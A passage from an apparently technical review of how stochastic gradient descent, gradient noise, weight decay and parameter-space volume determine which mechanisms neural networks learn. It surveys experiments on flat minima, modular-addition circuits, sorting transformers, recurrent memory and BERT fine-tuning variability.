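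Training could still resemble Bayesian sampling on a coarser scale. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training a million networks from different random starts. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Training stopped once a network classified every training image correctly at the end of a pass through the data. The researchers then recorded how each network labelled 100 new images, and treated networks that gave identical labels as having learned the same function.

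Mingard and colleagues compared the functions found by SGD with those in a million samples from an approximation to the Bayesian posterior, where each function is a labelling of 100 new images. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible labellings, so two unrelated procedures would almost never agree. These two had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. In each case, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The probability of a common function typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two procedures. On average, the SGD networks misclassified 1.88% of the images and the posterior samples 1.61%.

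The researchers found similar but sometimes looser agreement with other optimizers and network types, and on tasks involving clothing images, film reviews and radar data. They conclude that these networks work well on new data mainly because of the relation between parameters and functions, and that SGD has a smaller effect. In the terms of the population models, the agreement would come from supply bias.

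This is good evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't show which of several equivalent mechanisms training selects. All networks that give the same 100 labels count as one function, even if they work differently inside. SGD and the posterior could produce a given function equally often but split those cases between two mechanisms in opposite proportions. Training also stopped at the first perfect classification, which left no time for slow drift along the equal-loss set. One experiment continued training with Adagrad, an SGD variant, for 64 passes after the error had reached zero. The agreement remained close, but the researchers added no label noise.

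The comparison by Mingard and colleagues also relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They did not measure volume directly by sampling parameters and keeping the networks that fit. The small differences may matter too. A standard approximation to gradient descent, which assumes infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, missed functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. They suggest that the infinitely small steps may be responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

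### Guess and check

The direct way to sample by volume is to draw all parameters at random, keep the network if it fits the training data, and otherwise draw again. This is usually impractical for large datasets. If each draw had an even chance of getting each yes/no label right, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws, and fitting 60 would take about $10^{18}$.

In 2023, Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by this guess-and-check procedure did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better. Peleg and Hein disputed both findings, according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier experiments. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and greater width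 helped only gradient descent.

Alexander and colleagues settle the question for a simpler model. The model multiplies its weight matrices together, sometimes with an activation in between, to reproduce a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The hidden matrix has low rank, meaning it can be built from a few row and column patterns. Many other matrices fit the measurements equally well.

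Alexander and colleagues prove that, with linear, tanh or sine activations, guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider. In the limit, a network that fits the measurements predicts everything else no better than a random network chosen without using them. In the linear case, this is because each entry of the product is a sum of very many random contributions, so the entries become almost independent, and measuring some of them gives almost no information about the others. But gradient descent from small starting weights can recover the hidden matrix in wide networks too, so sampling by volume cannot explain why gradient descent succeeds there.

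Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks whose product is rescaled to a fixed size, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check improves with depth and becomes perfect as depth approaches infinity. This is probably because a single pattern usually dominates the product of many random matrices, so matrices of nearly the lowest possible rank occupy most of the volume. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

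Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They consider a large network drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data and have every weight between two fixed limits. If a much smaller network can explain the data, the large one will also be accurate on most new inputs, given enough data. They prove this by counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one.

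Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units and the small one needs only 10 units in each layer. The large network has nine million weights between its hidden layers. Controlling the 90,000 weights that lead into the small network's units is enough to protect it from interference. The remaining roughly 8.9 million can take any allowed value. A good solution of this kind therefore occupies a far larger volume of parameter space than one that has to fix most of its weights.

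The same count suggests that, among mechanisms with identical behaviour, those that need fewer units tend to occupy more parameter space. A mechanism that needs 20 units per layer would have to control 180,000 weights. But the count gives only a lower bound on each mechanism's volume, and the larger mechanism might have other sources of freedom that the count leaves out.

The two results about width are compatible. Madhow and Wang's theorem requires data in proportion to the large network's width, so it guarantees nothing if the width grows while the dataset stays the same size. They also show that the random network can remain accurate even when it has to fit training data in which a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Neither result shows how often SGD would find the same solutions.

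### How the prior and the parametrization affect volume

The volume of a region depends on how we write the parameters. Suppose the best value of a weight $w$ is zero and the loss rises as $w^2$, so the learning coefficient is 1/2. If we write the weight as $w=u^3$ and treat $u$ as the parameter, the network can represent the same functions, but the loss rises as $u^6$ and the coefficient falls to 1/6. With a million data points, the odds in favour of this solution improve by a factor of about 100, because a uniform prior over $u$ concentrates $w$ near zero.

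A smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, such as rescaling a unit, does not change the learning coefficient, but it can change how much prior probability a region has. No prior is correct for all purposes, though the distribution used to initialize the weights is a natural choice for comparison with training.

The same problem arises with programs. Murfet and Troiani describe a universal machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up that part's result in a built-in table instead of running it. Read errors in that part no longer affect the output, so the learning coefficient does not reflect how the part works. The coefficient is therefore a property of the program and its machine together.

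The free energy formula is also reliable only for very large amounts of data. In the one-parameter example, if the loss in the second region rises as $10{,}000\,w^4$ instead of $w^4$, the coefficients stay the same but the first region is more probable until there are about 9,000 observations. Murfet and Troiani warn that such lower-order terms may matter a great deal for programs. Because $n$ is the number of independent observations, further passes through the same data do not strengthen the preference, but they do give SGD more time to drift. Volume also does not reflect the order in which circuits form and compete during training, and that order can leave SGD with a mechanism that occupies little space.

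## Experiments that change or remove the noise

In theory, the entropic term strengthens as the step size increases and weakens as the batch size, the number of examples in each random sample, increases. Experimenters can vary either one, add noise, or remove sampling noise by computing every gradient on all the data. These experiments can show that noise changes which solution a network reaches, but most measure only flatness or accuracy, so they rarely show whether the new solution works differently inside.

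### How much noise it takes to leave a sharper minimum

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, simulated SGD in a valley with two parameters instead of training a network. The loss in their main example is

$$L(x,y)=0.004\,x^2+\tfrac12h(x)\,y^2,\qquad h(x)=8-2x^2+x^4 .$$

The floor of this valley slopes very slightly. Its lowest point is at $x=0$, where the curvature across the valley is 8. The flattest points are at $x=\pm1$, where the curvature is 7 but the loss is 0.004 higher. To imitate data sampling, each step uses a copy of the landscape shifted at random, with variance $2s$ in each direction.

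A short calculation gives the noise needed to leave the lowest point. The shifts make $y$ jitter with a variance of about $\eta s h$, so the average force along the valley is

$$-0.008\,x-\tfrac12h'(x)\,\eta s\,h(x)\approx(-0.008+16\,\eta s)\,x$$

near $x=0$. The slope of the floor pulls the system back, and the jitter pushes it towards lower curvature. The jitter wins when $\eta s$ exceeds 0.0005. For $\eta=0.04$ this gives a critical $s$ of 0.0125, and the simulations put it at 0.0105.

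SGD settles at the lowest point when the noise is below the threshold, and at flatter points as the noise increases above it, until the noise is so strong that training diverges. SGD takes much longer to settle near the threshold, so a run that stops too soon could be misleading about where SGD eventually settles.

The threshold exists because the flatter solutions have a slightly higher loss. It resembles the critical mutation rate in survival of the flattest. Both fall to zero when the competitors are equally good.

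### Early hopping between valleys

A real network's loss has many valleys, and drift along the floor of one valley cannot carry the network into another. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated when networks change valleys. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, saved copies of it at different times, and finished training each copy with gradients computed on all the data. This removes the sampling noise, so each copy descends to the bottom of the valley it is already in.

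Copies from early in training ended at sharper solutions, with a higher loss on new images, than later copies did. After a certain time, all the copies made nearly the same errors on new images. The researchers interpret this as a sign that SGD had stopped moving between valleys, which they call freezing.

The experiment varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting, all from the same starting weights. Larger steps and smaller batches delayed freezing, even after adjusting for the distance that larger steps cover. They also led to final solutions that were flatter and further apart, though accuracy on new images hardly changed.

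The delay matters because stronger noise would otherwise weaken the preference for flat valleys. In the researchers' model, two equally deep valleys differ in curvature, and the ridge between them rises during training. If one valley has 1.5 times the curvature of the other, and the ridge is four times as high as the noise level in the sharper valley, their formula gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the flatter valley. Doubling the noise reduces the odds to about 3 to 1. But a noisier system also keeps hopping between the valleys until the ridge is high even relative to the stronger noise, and by then the odds have risen again.

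In most settings, freezing occurred by the time the network first classified all the training images correctly. Much of the selection therefore took place before the network reached the equal-loss set, whereas the slow drift under label noise happens afterwards. Early hopping can also move a network between regions that late drift could not connect.

The study tells valleys apart by the errors networks make on new images, so the networks it distinguishes can behave identically only on the training images. Like the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, it cannot distinguish mechanisms that also behave identically on new images.

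### Curvature as a barrier

High curvature can keep a network near one solution even if no ridge of higher loss separates that solution from another. Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found in 2018 that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect separately trained networks, but SGD rarely travels along these paths.

In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They connected pairs of trained networks by chains of intermediate networks, adjusted to keep the loss low. The loss was often lower along the chains than at the ends, but its curvature rose sharply in the middle.

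They then placed networks on one of these paths and trained them with SGD, moving them back to the nearest point on the path after every 15 steps. Moving them back after every step would have removed the drift, which takes several steps to build up. The networks returned to the nearer end of the path, even where this raised the loss slightly. They returned faster with smaller batches and larger steps, and Adam and momentum also strengthened the effect.

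Di Carlo and colleagues call the region of high curvature an entropic barrier. It is like a bridge of fragile genotypes between two robust parts of a neutral set. A population can cross it, but the members on the bridge leave fewer working descendants. The paper's illustrative formula overstates the force by a factor of two because it omits a factor of one half from the derivative of the loss, but the experiments do not depend on this formula.

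The experiment shows which way noise pushes a network along a chosen path, but not how often an unconstrained network would cross, since ordinary SGD left the path and moved in other directions. The method for finding paths may also be biased towards those with high curvature in the middle, although curvature rose similarly along straight lines between networks.

For the straight lines, they trained networks together for the first part of a run, then gave each one the data in a different order. When the networks separated early, a ridge of high loss lay between their final solutions. When they separated later, the ridge was mostly gone, but the curvature still rose between the solutions. A deeper network on a dataset with 100 classes showed the same pattern. This suggests that loss differences have more influence on which region a network ends up in early in training, and curvature has more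 influence later.

*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) examined whether a network can escape a minimum late in training if the step size repeatedly jumps back up. Networks trained this way crossed ridges of higher loss, but the experiments did not support the stronger claim that the networks settle into and escape from several separate minima.

Even a successful crossing might not replace one mechanism with another that produces the same behaviour. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that networks along these connecting paths compute different functions and make different predictions on new data.

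### Noise that depends on the data

Any random noise can move a network's parameters, but gradient noise varies with how much the gradients differ between training examples. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) tested whether this dependence matters by comparing plain gradient descent, SGD, and gradient descent with added noise that didn't depend on the data.

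Each training loss was the average of 30 functions of two parameters, drawn with replacement from 30 candidates. Every candidate had a minimum at the point $(7,7)$, plus a second peak or dip at one of eight other points. Because some candidates could be drawn more than once, a training loss could have a deep minimum that was mostly an accident of the sample. The researchers made ten such training sets and ran each method from 100 starting points for 200 steps.

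SGD averaged a test loss of 5.33, compared with 11 or more for each of the other methods. In one example, the accidental minimum at $(7,1)$ was both deeper and wider than the one at $(7,7)$, but SGD ended at $(7,7)$. All the candidates have a minimum at $(7,7)$, so each one's gradient is close to zero there. At $(7,1)$ the gradients of different candidates cancel only on average, so SGD's steps keep moving it.

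This result fits the entropic term, which penalizes the mean squared sample gradient, better than it fits a general preference for flatness. It also agrees with the result for linear networks, where unequal label noise led SGD to sharper solutions. However, the two minima differ in training loss as well as in noise, so SGD was not choosing between solutions that fit the training data equally well. SGD also did poorly from some starting points, and Lan and colleagues describe one of them in detail.

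They also trained a network on images of clothing with an explicit penalty on the squared gradients of individual samples, which has the same form as the entropic term. On average over three runs, small penalties lowered the loss on new images. Larger penalties could raise it when the step size was also large.

### Matching SGD without noise

If SGD's advantage comes from the average effect of its noise, training should work as well when that effect is added to the loss and the noise is removed. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, using ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10. They measured accuracy on images outside the training set and averaged it over five runs.

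| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 images | 95.70% |
| All 50,000 images at each step, 300 steps | 75.42% |
| The same with 3,000 steps and a new step-size schedule | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and twice the step size | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping shortens a step when the gradient is too large, which keeps training stable. Longer training and clipping together closed about nine-tenths of the gap, so poor optimization caused most of it. The gradient penalty was the average squared gradient over fixed blocks of 32 images, multiplied by a quarter of the step size. This is the entropic term without the random sampling. Doubling the step size without the penalty did not help.

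The penalty only approximated SGD's bias, because the step size was up to eight times as large as in the SGD runs and the blocks were a quarter of the size. Still, adding a penalty to SGD raised accuracy only to 95.81%. Geiping and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty replaces something SGD already provides.

These runs still flipped and cropped the training images at random. To remove that noise too, the researchers made ten altered versions of every image in advance and trained on the whole enlarged set. The noise-free procedure reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

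In another run, SGD reached 95.25% with the same small batches in the same order on every pass through the data, so fresh randomness was not essential. Adding simple noise to gradients computed on all the data did not close the gap, as one kind gave 61.41% and another 79.25%. Like the experiment by Lan and colleagues, these results suggest that the relation between the noise and the data matters more than randomness itself.

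The study refutes the claim that networks need gradient noise to do well on new images, but not the theory of the entropic term, since the successful procedure included that term explicitly. Equal accuracy also does not show that the two procedures reach the same solution, because two networks that each misclassify 4.3% of images could make entirely different errors.

### Does flatness predict accuracy on new data?

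Much of the interest in SGD's noise comes from the idea that flat solutions do better on new data. In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper solutions and lower accuracy on new data. Later comparisons of small image-recognition networks also found that flatter solutions tended to be more accurate on new data. But Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that plain flatness depends on how a network scales its weights.

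Adaptive sharpness avoids this problem by changing each weight in proportion to its size. For small random changes, it is proportional to

$$\sum_i H_{ii}\,w_i^2 ,$$

where $w_i$ is a weight and $H_{ii}$ is the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. For the pass-through unit with an input of 1, this sum is 2 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, unlike the plain trace.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested several versions of adaptive sharpness on larger networks. One comparison used 56 vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, which differed in settings such as weight decay and the alteration of training images. The correlation between sharpness and errors on new images was close to zero or negative, and where it was negative, sharper networks tended to make fewer errors.

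The researchers also examined networks that had learned from other images or text before training on a new task. Overall, sharpness correlated better with training settings such as the step size than with accuracy. This could explain the earlier correlations. If larger steps make solutions flatter and also improve accuracy for another reason, flatter solutions will be more accurate even if flatness itself has no effect on accuracy. In other tasks, larger steps may reduce accuracy, which reverses the correlation.

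The dispute over sharpness has continued. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure and reports that it correlates strongly with performance on new data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that how sharp a solution should be depends on the complexity of the function the network has learned, so flat solutions are not always preferable. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) relates measures like adaptive sharpness to how stable a network's outputs are when its internal activity changes. This is closer to a question about mechanism, but the paper's experiments found no significant correlation for relative flatness, another measure that is unaffected by rescaling.

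Noise could still make SGD more likely to reach flat solutions even if flatness predicts accuracy poorly. Di Carlo and colleagues note that the ordinary Hessian affects SGD however well it predicts performance.

Flatness can also change without a change in mechanism. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its output weights by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident but leaves its answers the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that even adaptive sharpness then falls towards zero, and they rescale the outputs to correct for this. The digit-recognition study measured flatness from the ordinary Hessian while its networks' outputs became more extreme. Some of the flatness it found may therefore reflect greater confidence, and the paper attributes some of the increase in flatness during noise-free training to rescaled units.

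## Small networks whose mechanisms have been identified

Researchers have worked out how some small trained networks compute their answers, so they can see which mechanism training produces and, in some cases, count how often each one arises. One of the most studied tasks is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 because counting starts again after 12.

### The clock and the pizza

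*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that transformers learn for this task. A transformer is a network in which a step called attention combines information from different parts of the input before ordinary layers process it. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, where 10 is 300 degrees clockwise from 12 and 3 is 90 degrees.

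The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, and attention can do this.

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is at 195 degrees, and doubling gives 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. Ordinary layers can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ and ReLU units can compute absolute values.

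The pizza algorithm works badly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between 6 and 7 is 0.97 from the centre, but the midpoint between 10 and 3 is only 0.26 from it. For exact opposites, the midpoint is at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on the numbers from 0 to 58. When they kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while a clock network with three circles got every answer right.

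This weakness helps to tell the algorithms apart, because a pizza network gives the correct answer a lower score when the inputs are far apart on its circles, whereas a clock network's score hardly depends on that distance. Their gradients also differ. A pizza network uses only the average of the two points, so its output responds equally to a small shift in either one, which is generally not true of a clock network. On a scale where 100% means identical responses, a typical pizza network scored 99% and a typical clock network 33%.

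The researchers kept only networks that answered every held-out question correctly. Clock and pizza networks therefore give the same answers, but with different confidence, so their losses may differ.

The attention rate influences which of the two algorithms a network learns. At a rate of 0, attention gives both inputs the same fixed weight, and at a rate of 1 the network learns the weights. One-layer networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks switched at higher rates. These results apply to a minority of the runs, because only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

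Random sampling of the data cannot explain the switch, because every training step used all the training data. The most likely explanation is accessibility, since a low attention rate weakens the multiplication that the clock needs. But training also included strong weight decay, and a clock network with weakened attention would need larger weights to compensate, so weight decay may also have contributed to the switch. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. The balance between mechanisms can also change during training. One network with ordinary attention showed an early pizza-like pattern that later faded.

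### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, a remainder of 3 after division by 7 leaves the candidates 3, 10, 17 and so on, and a remainder of 10 after division by 13 leaves 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the only number up to 90 that fits both is 10.

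Each circle in a network narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the groups from all the circles overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. In all of them, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which counting starts again.

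Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally. They examined the signals that reach the first ordinary layer after attention. A clock would have added the angles by then, so the signals for all pairs of inputs would form a ring, whereas a pizza's midpoints would fill a disc. The researchers found a disc with both fixed and learned attention, even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock.

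This is good evidence against a pure clock, but some differences remain. A few units in the networks with learned attention respond directly to the sum of the angles, and the gradient test gave very different results for the two kinds of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained the two kinds with different step sizes and amounts of weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause of these differences.

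The dispute is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Even if clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm, noise, weight decay or damage may affect them differently, and comparing their geometry cannot rule this out.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

Modular addition is also a standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training examples and a generalizing circuit calculates them, so the two behave identically only on those examples.

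In this account, weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights to reach the same confidence. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a generalizing circuit needs the same amount for any number of examples. If memorizing one example adds 0.1 to the sum of squared weights and the generalizing circuit adds 100 in total, memorizing has the smaller penalty below 1,000 examples and generalizing has the smaller penalty above that. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the crossover stays at 1,000.

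Experiments with one-layer transformers agreed with the account. Memorizing became less efficient as the dataset grew, while the efficiency of generalizing stayed the same. Networks that had already generalized lost their accuracy on new examples when training continued on a dataset below a critical size. As the calculation with two penalties would suggest, their final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

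The difference in weight-decay penalty between the circuits explains which one the network ends up using. The generalizing circuit appears later because it is less accessible and takes longer to develop. The best evidence for the role of the penalty comes from the networks that stopped generalizing. They already had the generalizing circuit, so they would have kept it if the order of learning alone decided the outcome. This explanation does not apply to training without weight decay unless something else favours small weights there.

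### Counting sorting algorithms

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) counted how often each of two mechanisms appeared across many random starts. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, they trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. One attention layer is enough for this task, so the second is spare.

The researchers tested whether each trained network used its spare layer by removing that layer's attention. In almost every network, accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. They call the networks that didn't need the second attention layer single-stage and the others two-stage.

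In a single-stage network, attention picks out a few candidates for the next number in the sorted list, and later layers select among them. In a two-stage network, the first attention layer can supply a rough upper limit, and the second then searches between the current number and that limit. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a particular number, the second layer usually selected a number below it. The layers also divide the work by gap size, with the first often handling small gaps between neighbouring numbers by itself and the second handling large ones.

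With numbers from 1 to 128 and starting weights that had a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 networks were two-stage. Small changes to these standard deviations had a large effect. When the researchers raised the second layer's to 0.013, all 100 networks were two-stage. When they instead raised the first layer's to 0.012, none were.

The order of the training data was the same in all runs, so the random starting weights alone determined which mechanism each network learned. The outcome of a single run is therefore chance, but the large shifts show that each mechanism's accessibility determines its odds. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second becomes useful, training does not push the second to take part.

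Harder tasks also produced more two-stage networks. With numbers up to 64, nearly all networks were single-stage, whereas with numbers up to 512 most were two-stage. Widening the networks had the opposite effect. As the vector representing each number grew from 32 to 80 dimensions, the two-stage share fell from all networks to none. This may be because wider networks can tell numbers apart with smaller weights, which are easier to reach when the initial weights are small.

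Noise does not seem to move networks between the two mechanisms late in training. In the experiment on width, 775 networks continued training from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, and none switched mechanisms, though 16 stopped solving the task. But the researchers did not vary the gradient noise, so noise earlier in training could still have influenced which mechanism each network learned. They also did not test whether one mechanism needs larger weights overall.

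The two mechanisms produce the same output only on inputs that training is likely to include. Single-stage networks fail to sort lists of consecutive numbers, such as 40 to 55 in random order. A random list of 16 numbers up to 128 is consecutive about once in $10^{18}$ draws, and training uses only about 250 million lists. Single-stage networks also make more mistakes on longer lists, where neighbouring values are closer together, while two-stage networks sort these lists almost perfectly.

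When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better on longer lists, so using both layers is not always better for new inputs. Networks with four layers learned to rely on one, two, three or all four attention layers, depending on the starting weights, which shows that the split into two clusters does not extend to every architecture.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses a similar method on a much larger scale, with several thousand random starts. Its three-layer transformers can predict the next symbol in a sequence with any of three induction circuits, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copy what came after it. After training, the researchers kept only one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner. The starting weights influence which circuit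 wins. This method always produces a single winner, even if a network relies on more than one circuit.

### Memory in recurrent networks

Recurrent networks feed their activity back into themselves, which lets them remember earlier inputs. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that such networks could learn qualitatively different solutions even when they were trained with identical settings and gave the same outputs in training. After simplifying each network's internal dynamics, the researchers could sort the networks into a handful of classes. Because the settings were identical, chance must have decided which class each network ended up in.

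Chance may affect only some parts of a mechanism. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the internal structure varied from run to run, but the units that generated the slow theta rhythm nearly always formed a relatively independent group.

Repeated training can also miss mechanisms that a network could learn, so counting mechanisms across ordinary runs shows only which ones training favours. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalized each for activity that resembled that of the earlier ones. Standard solutions hold information in stable or slowly changing patterns of activity, but the penalized networks held it in patterns that changed continually. They sometimes did better than the standard solutions under difficult new conditions.

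Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, calculate which mechanisms are favoured by penalties on weight size and on activity. Their linear network receives a number and must reproduce it after a delay. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in a single pattern of activity that hardly fades. The solution with the least activity passes the signal through a long chain of patterns and amplifies it on the way, so that activity is high only around the time of recall.

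The difference in activity can be large. Suppose the delay lasts ten times as long as activity takes to fade in an isolated unit. If a single fading pattern holds a stored value of 1, the total squared activity is at least $10e\approx27$. Qian and Pehlevan's formula gives a total of about 0.3 for a suitable 100-unit chain, but the chain needs much larger weights.

Even without an explicit penalty on weights, gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the one with the smallest weights. The mechanism that training reaches most easily can therefore be the same one that weight decay would favour. The low-activity solutions are also the most sensitive to random disturbances in the units' activity while the network runs. Since these disturbances do not affect the training steps, the result does not show which solution gradient noise would select.

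### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same image

Evolution and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can produce different mechanisms for the same output. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares evolved and SGD-trained networks that draw the same image but differ internally. The paper proposes that SGD tends to produce "fractured" representations, which split up information that belongs together, and "entangled" ones, in which functions that should be independent affect each other. In a network that draws a face, for example, separate parts might draw the two eyes, and a change to one eye might also distort the mouth.

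The population models suggest that one possible reason for such a difference is that mutations often damage entangled networks, in which case a large evolving population should contain fewer of them. But evolution and SGD also differ in how they generate changes and in the intermediate solutions they pass through, so the comparison cannot show that robustness is the cause. Varying the mutation rate or population size while keeping the target image fixed would be a more direct test. Fractured networks might even be robust in some ways because they contain redundant functions, much as Kikuchi's robust gene circuits had spare paths.

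### Paths between mechanisms that use different cues

A network can sometimes get the right answer from either of two cues. For example, if every cow in the training images stands on grass, a network can recognize cows by their shape or by the background. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) studies how the similarity of two networks' mechanisms relates to the low-loss paths between them. If a path of equal loss connects networks that use different mechanisms, noise or weight decay could in principle move a network from one mechanism to the other.

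The outcome depends on the parametrization, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two cues $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in training, and the desired output is their common value. A network with output $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ fits perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. It can use either cue alone or any mixture of the two, and these solutions all lie on a straight line of zero loss.

Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. Label noise also pushes both weights equally, so it doesn't favour any solution. The starting weights therefore determine how much the network relies on each cue. Weight decay, however, favours an even split, because $0.5^2+0.5^2$ is less than $1^2+0^2$.

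The result changes if each cue passes through a chain of three weights, so that $w_i=u_iv_iz_i$. If the cues are always $\pm1$, the smallest possible trace of the Hessian and the smallest possible sum of squared weights are

$$3\left(|w_1|^{4/3}+|w_2|^{4/3}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad3\left(|w_1|^{2/3}+|w_2|^{2/3}\right).$$

Relying on one cue gives a trace of 3 and a sum of squares of 3, while an even split between the cues gives 2.4 and 3.8. Label noise lowers the trace, so it favours using both cues. Weight decay lowers the sum of squares, so it favours using only one. With chains of two weights, both quantities equal 2 for every split, so neither label noise nor weight decay favours any split over another.

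## Language models that agree in training and differ elsewhere

To decide whether one sentence follows from another, a language model can use the sentences' grammar or just check whether they contain the same words. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on this task. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the final layer, which chooses the answer. On new sentences of the kind used in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow.

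Even on ordinary sentences the copies were not exactly equivalent, and two of them gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more accurate copies as using syntax and the others as treating a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. Citing Juneja and colleagues (2022), it also reports that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. Slow drift along an equal-loss set would therefore not turn one kind of copy into the other, and chance during fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) must have decided which basin each copy entered.

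Some differences between runs are only measurement noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a different task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality. McCoy and colleagues used the smaller size, but their spread of 66 points is far too wide for this kind of noise to explain.

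D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in systems for medical imaging, health records and computer vision. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Underspecification gives different defects in different runs. Some other failures should recur in every run. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in the training photographs, for example, the most accurate model has to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues describe the choice among equally good models as arbitrary, but the models need not be equally likely, and later experiments on language models found that training strongly favoured some solutions over others.

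### Narrow and general misalignment

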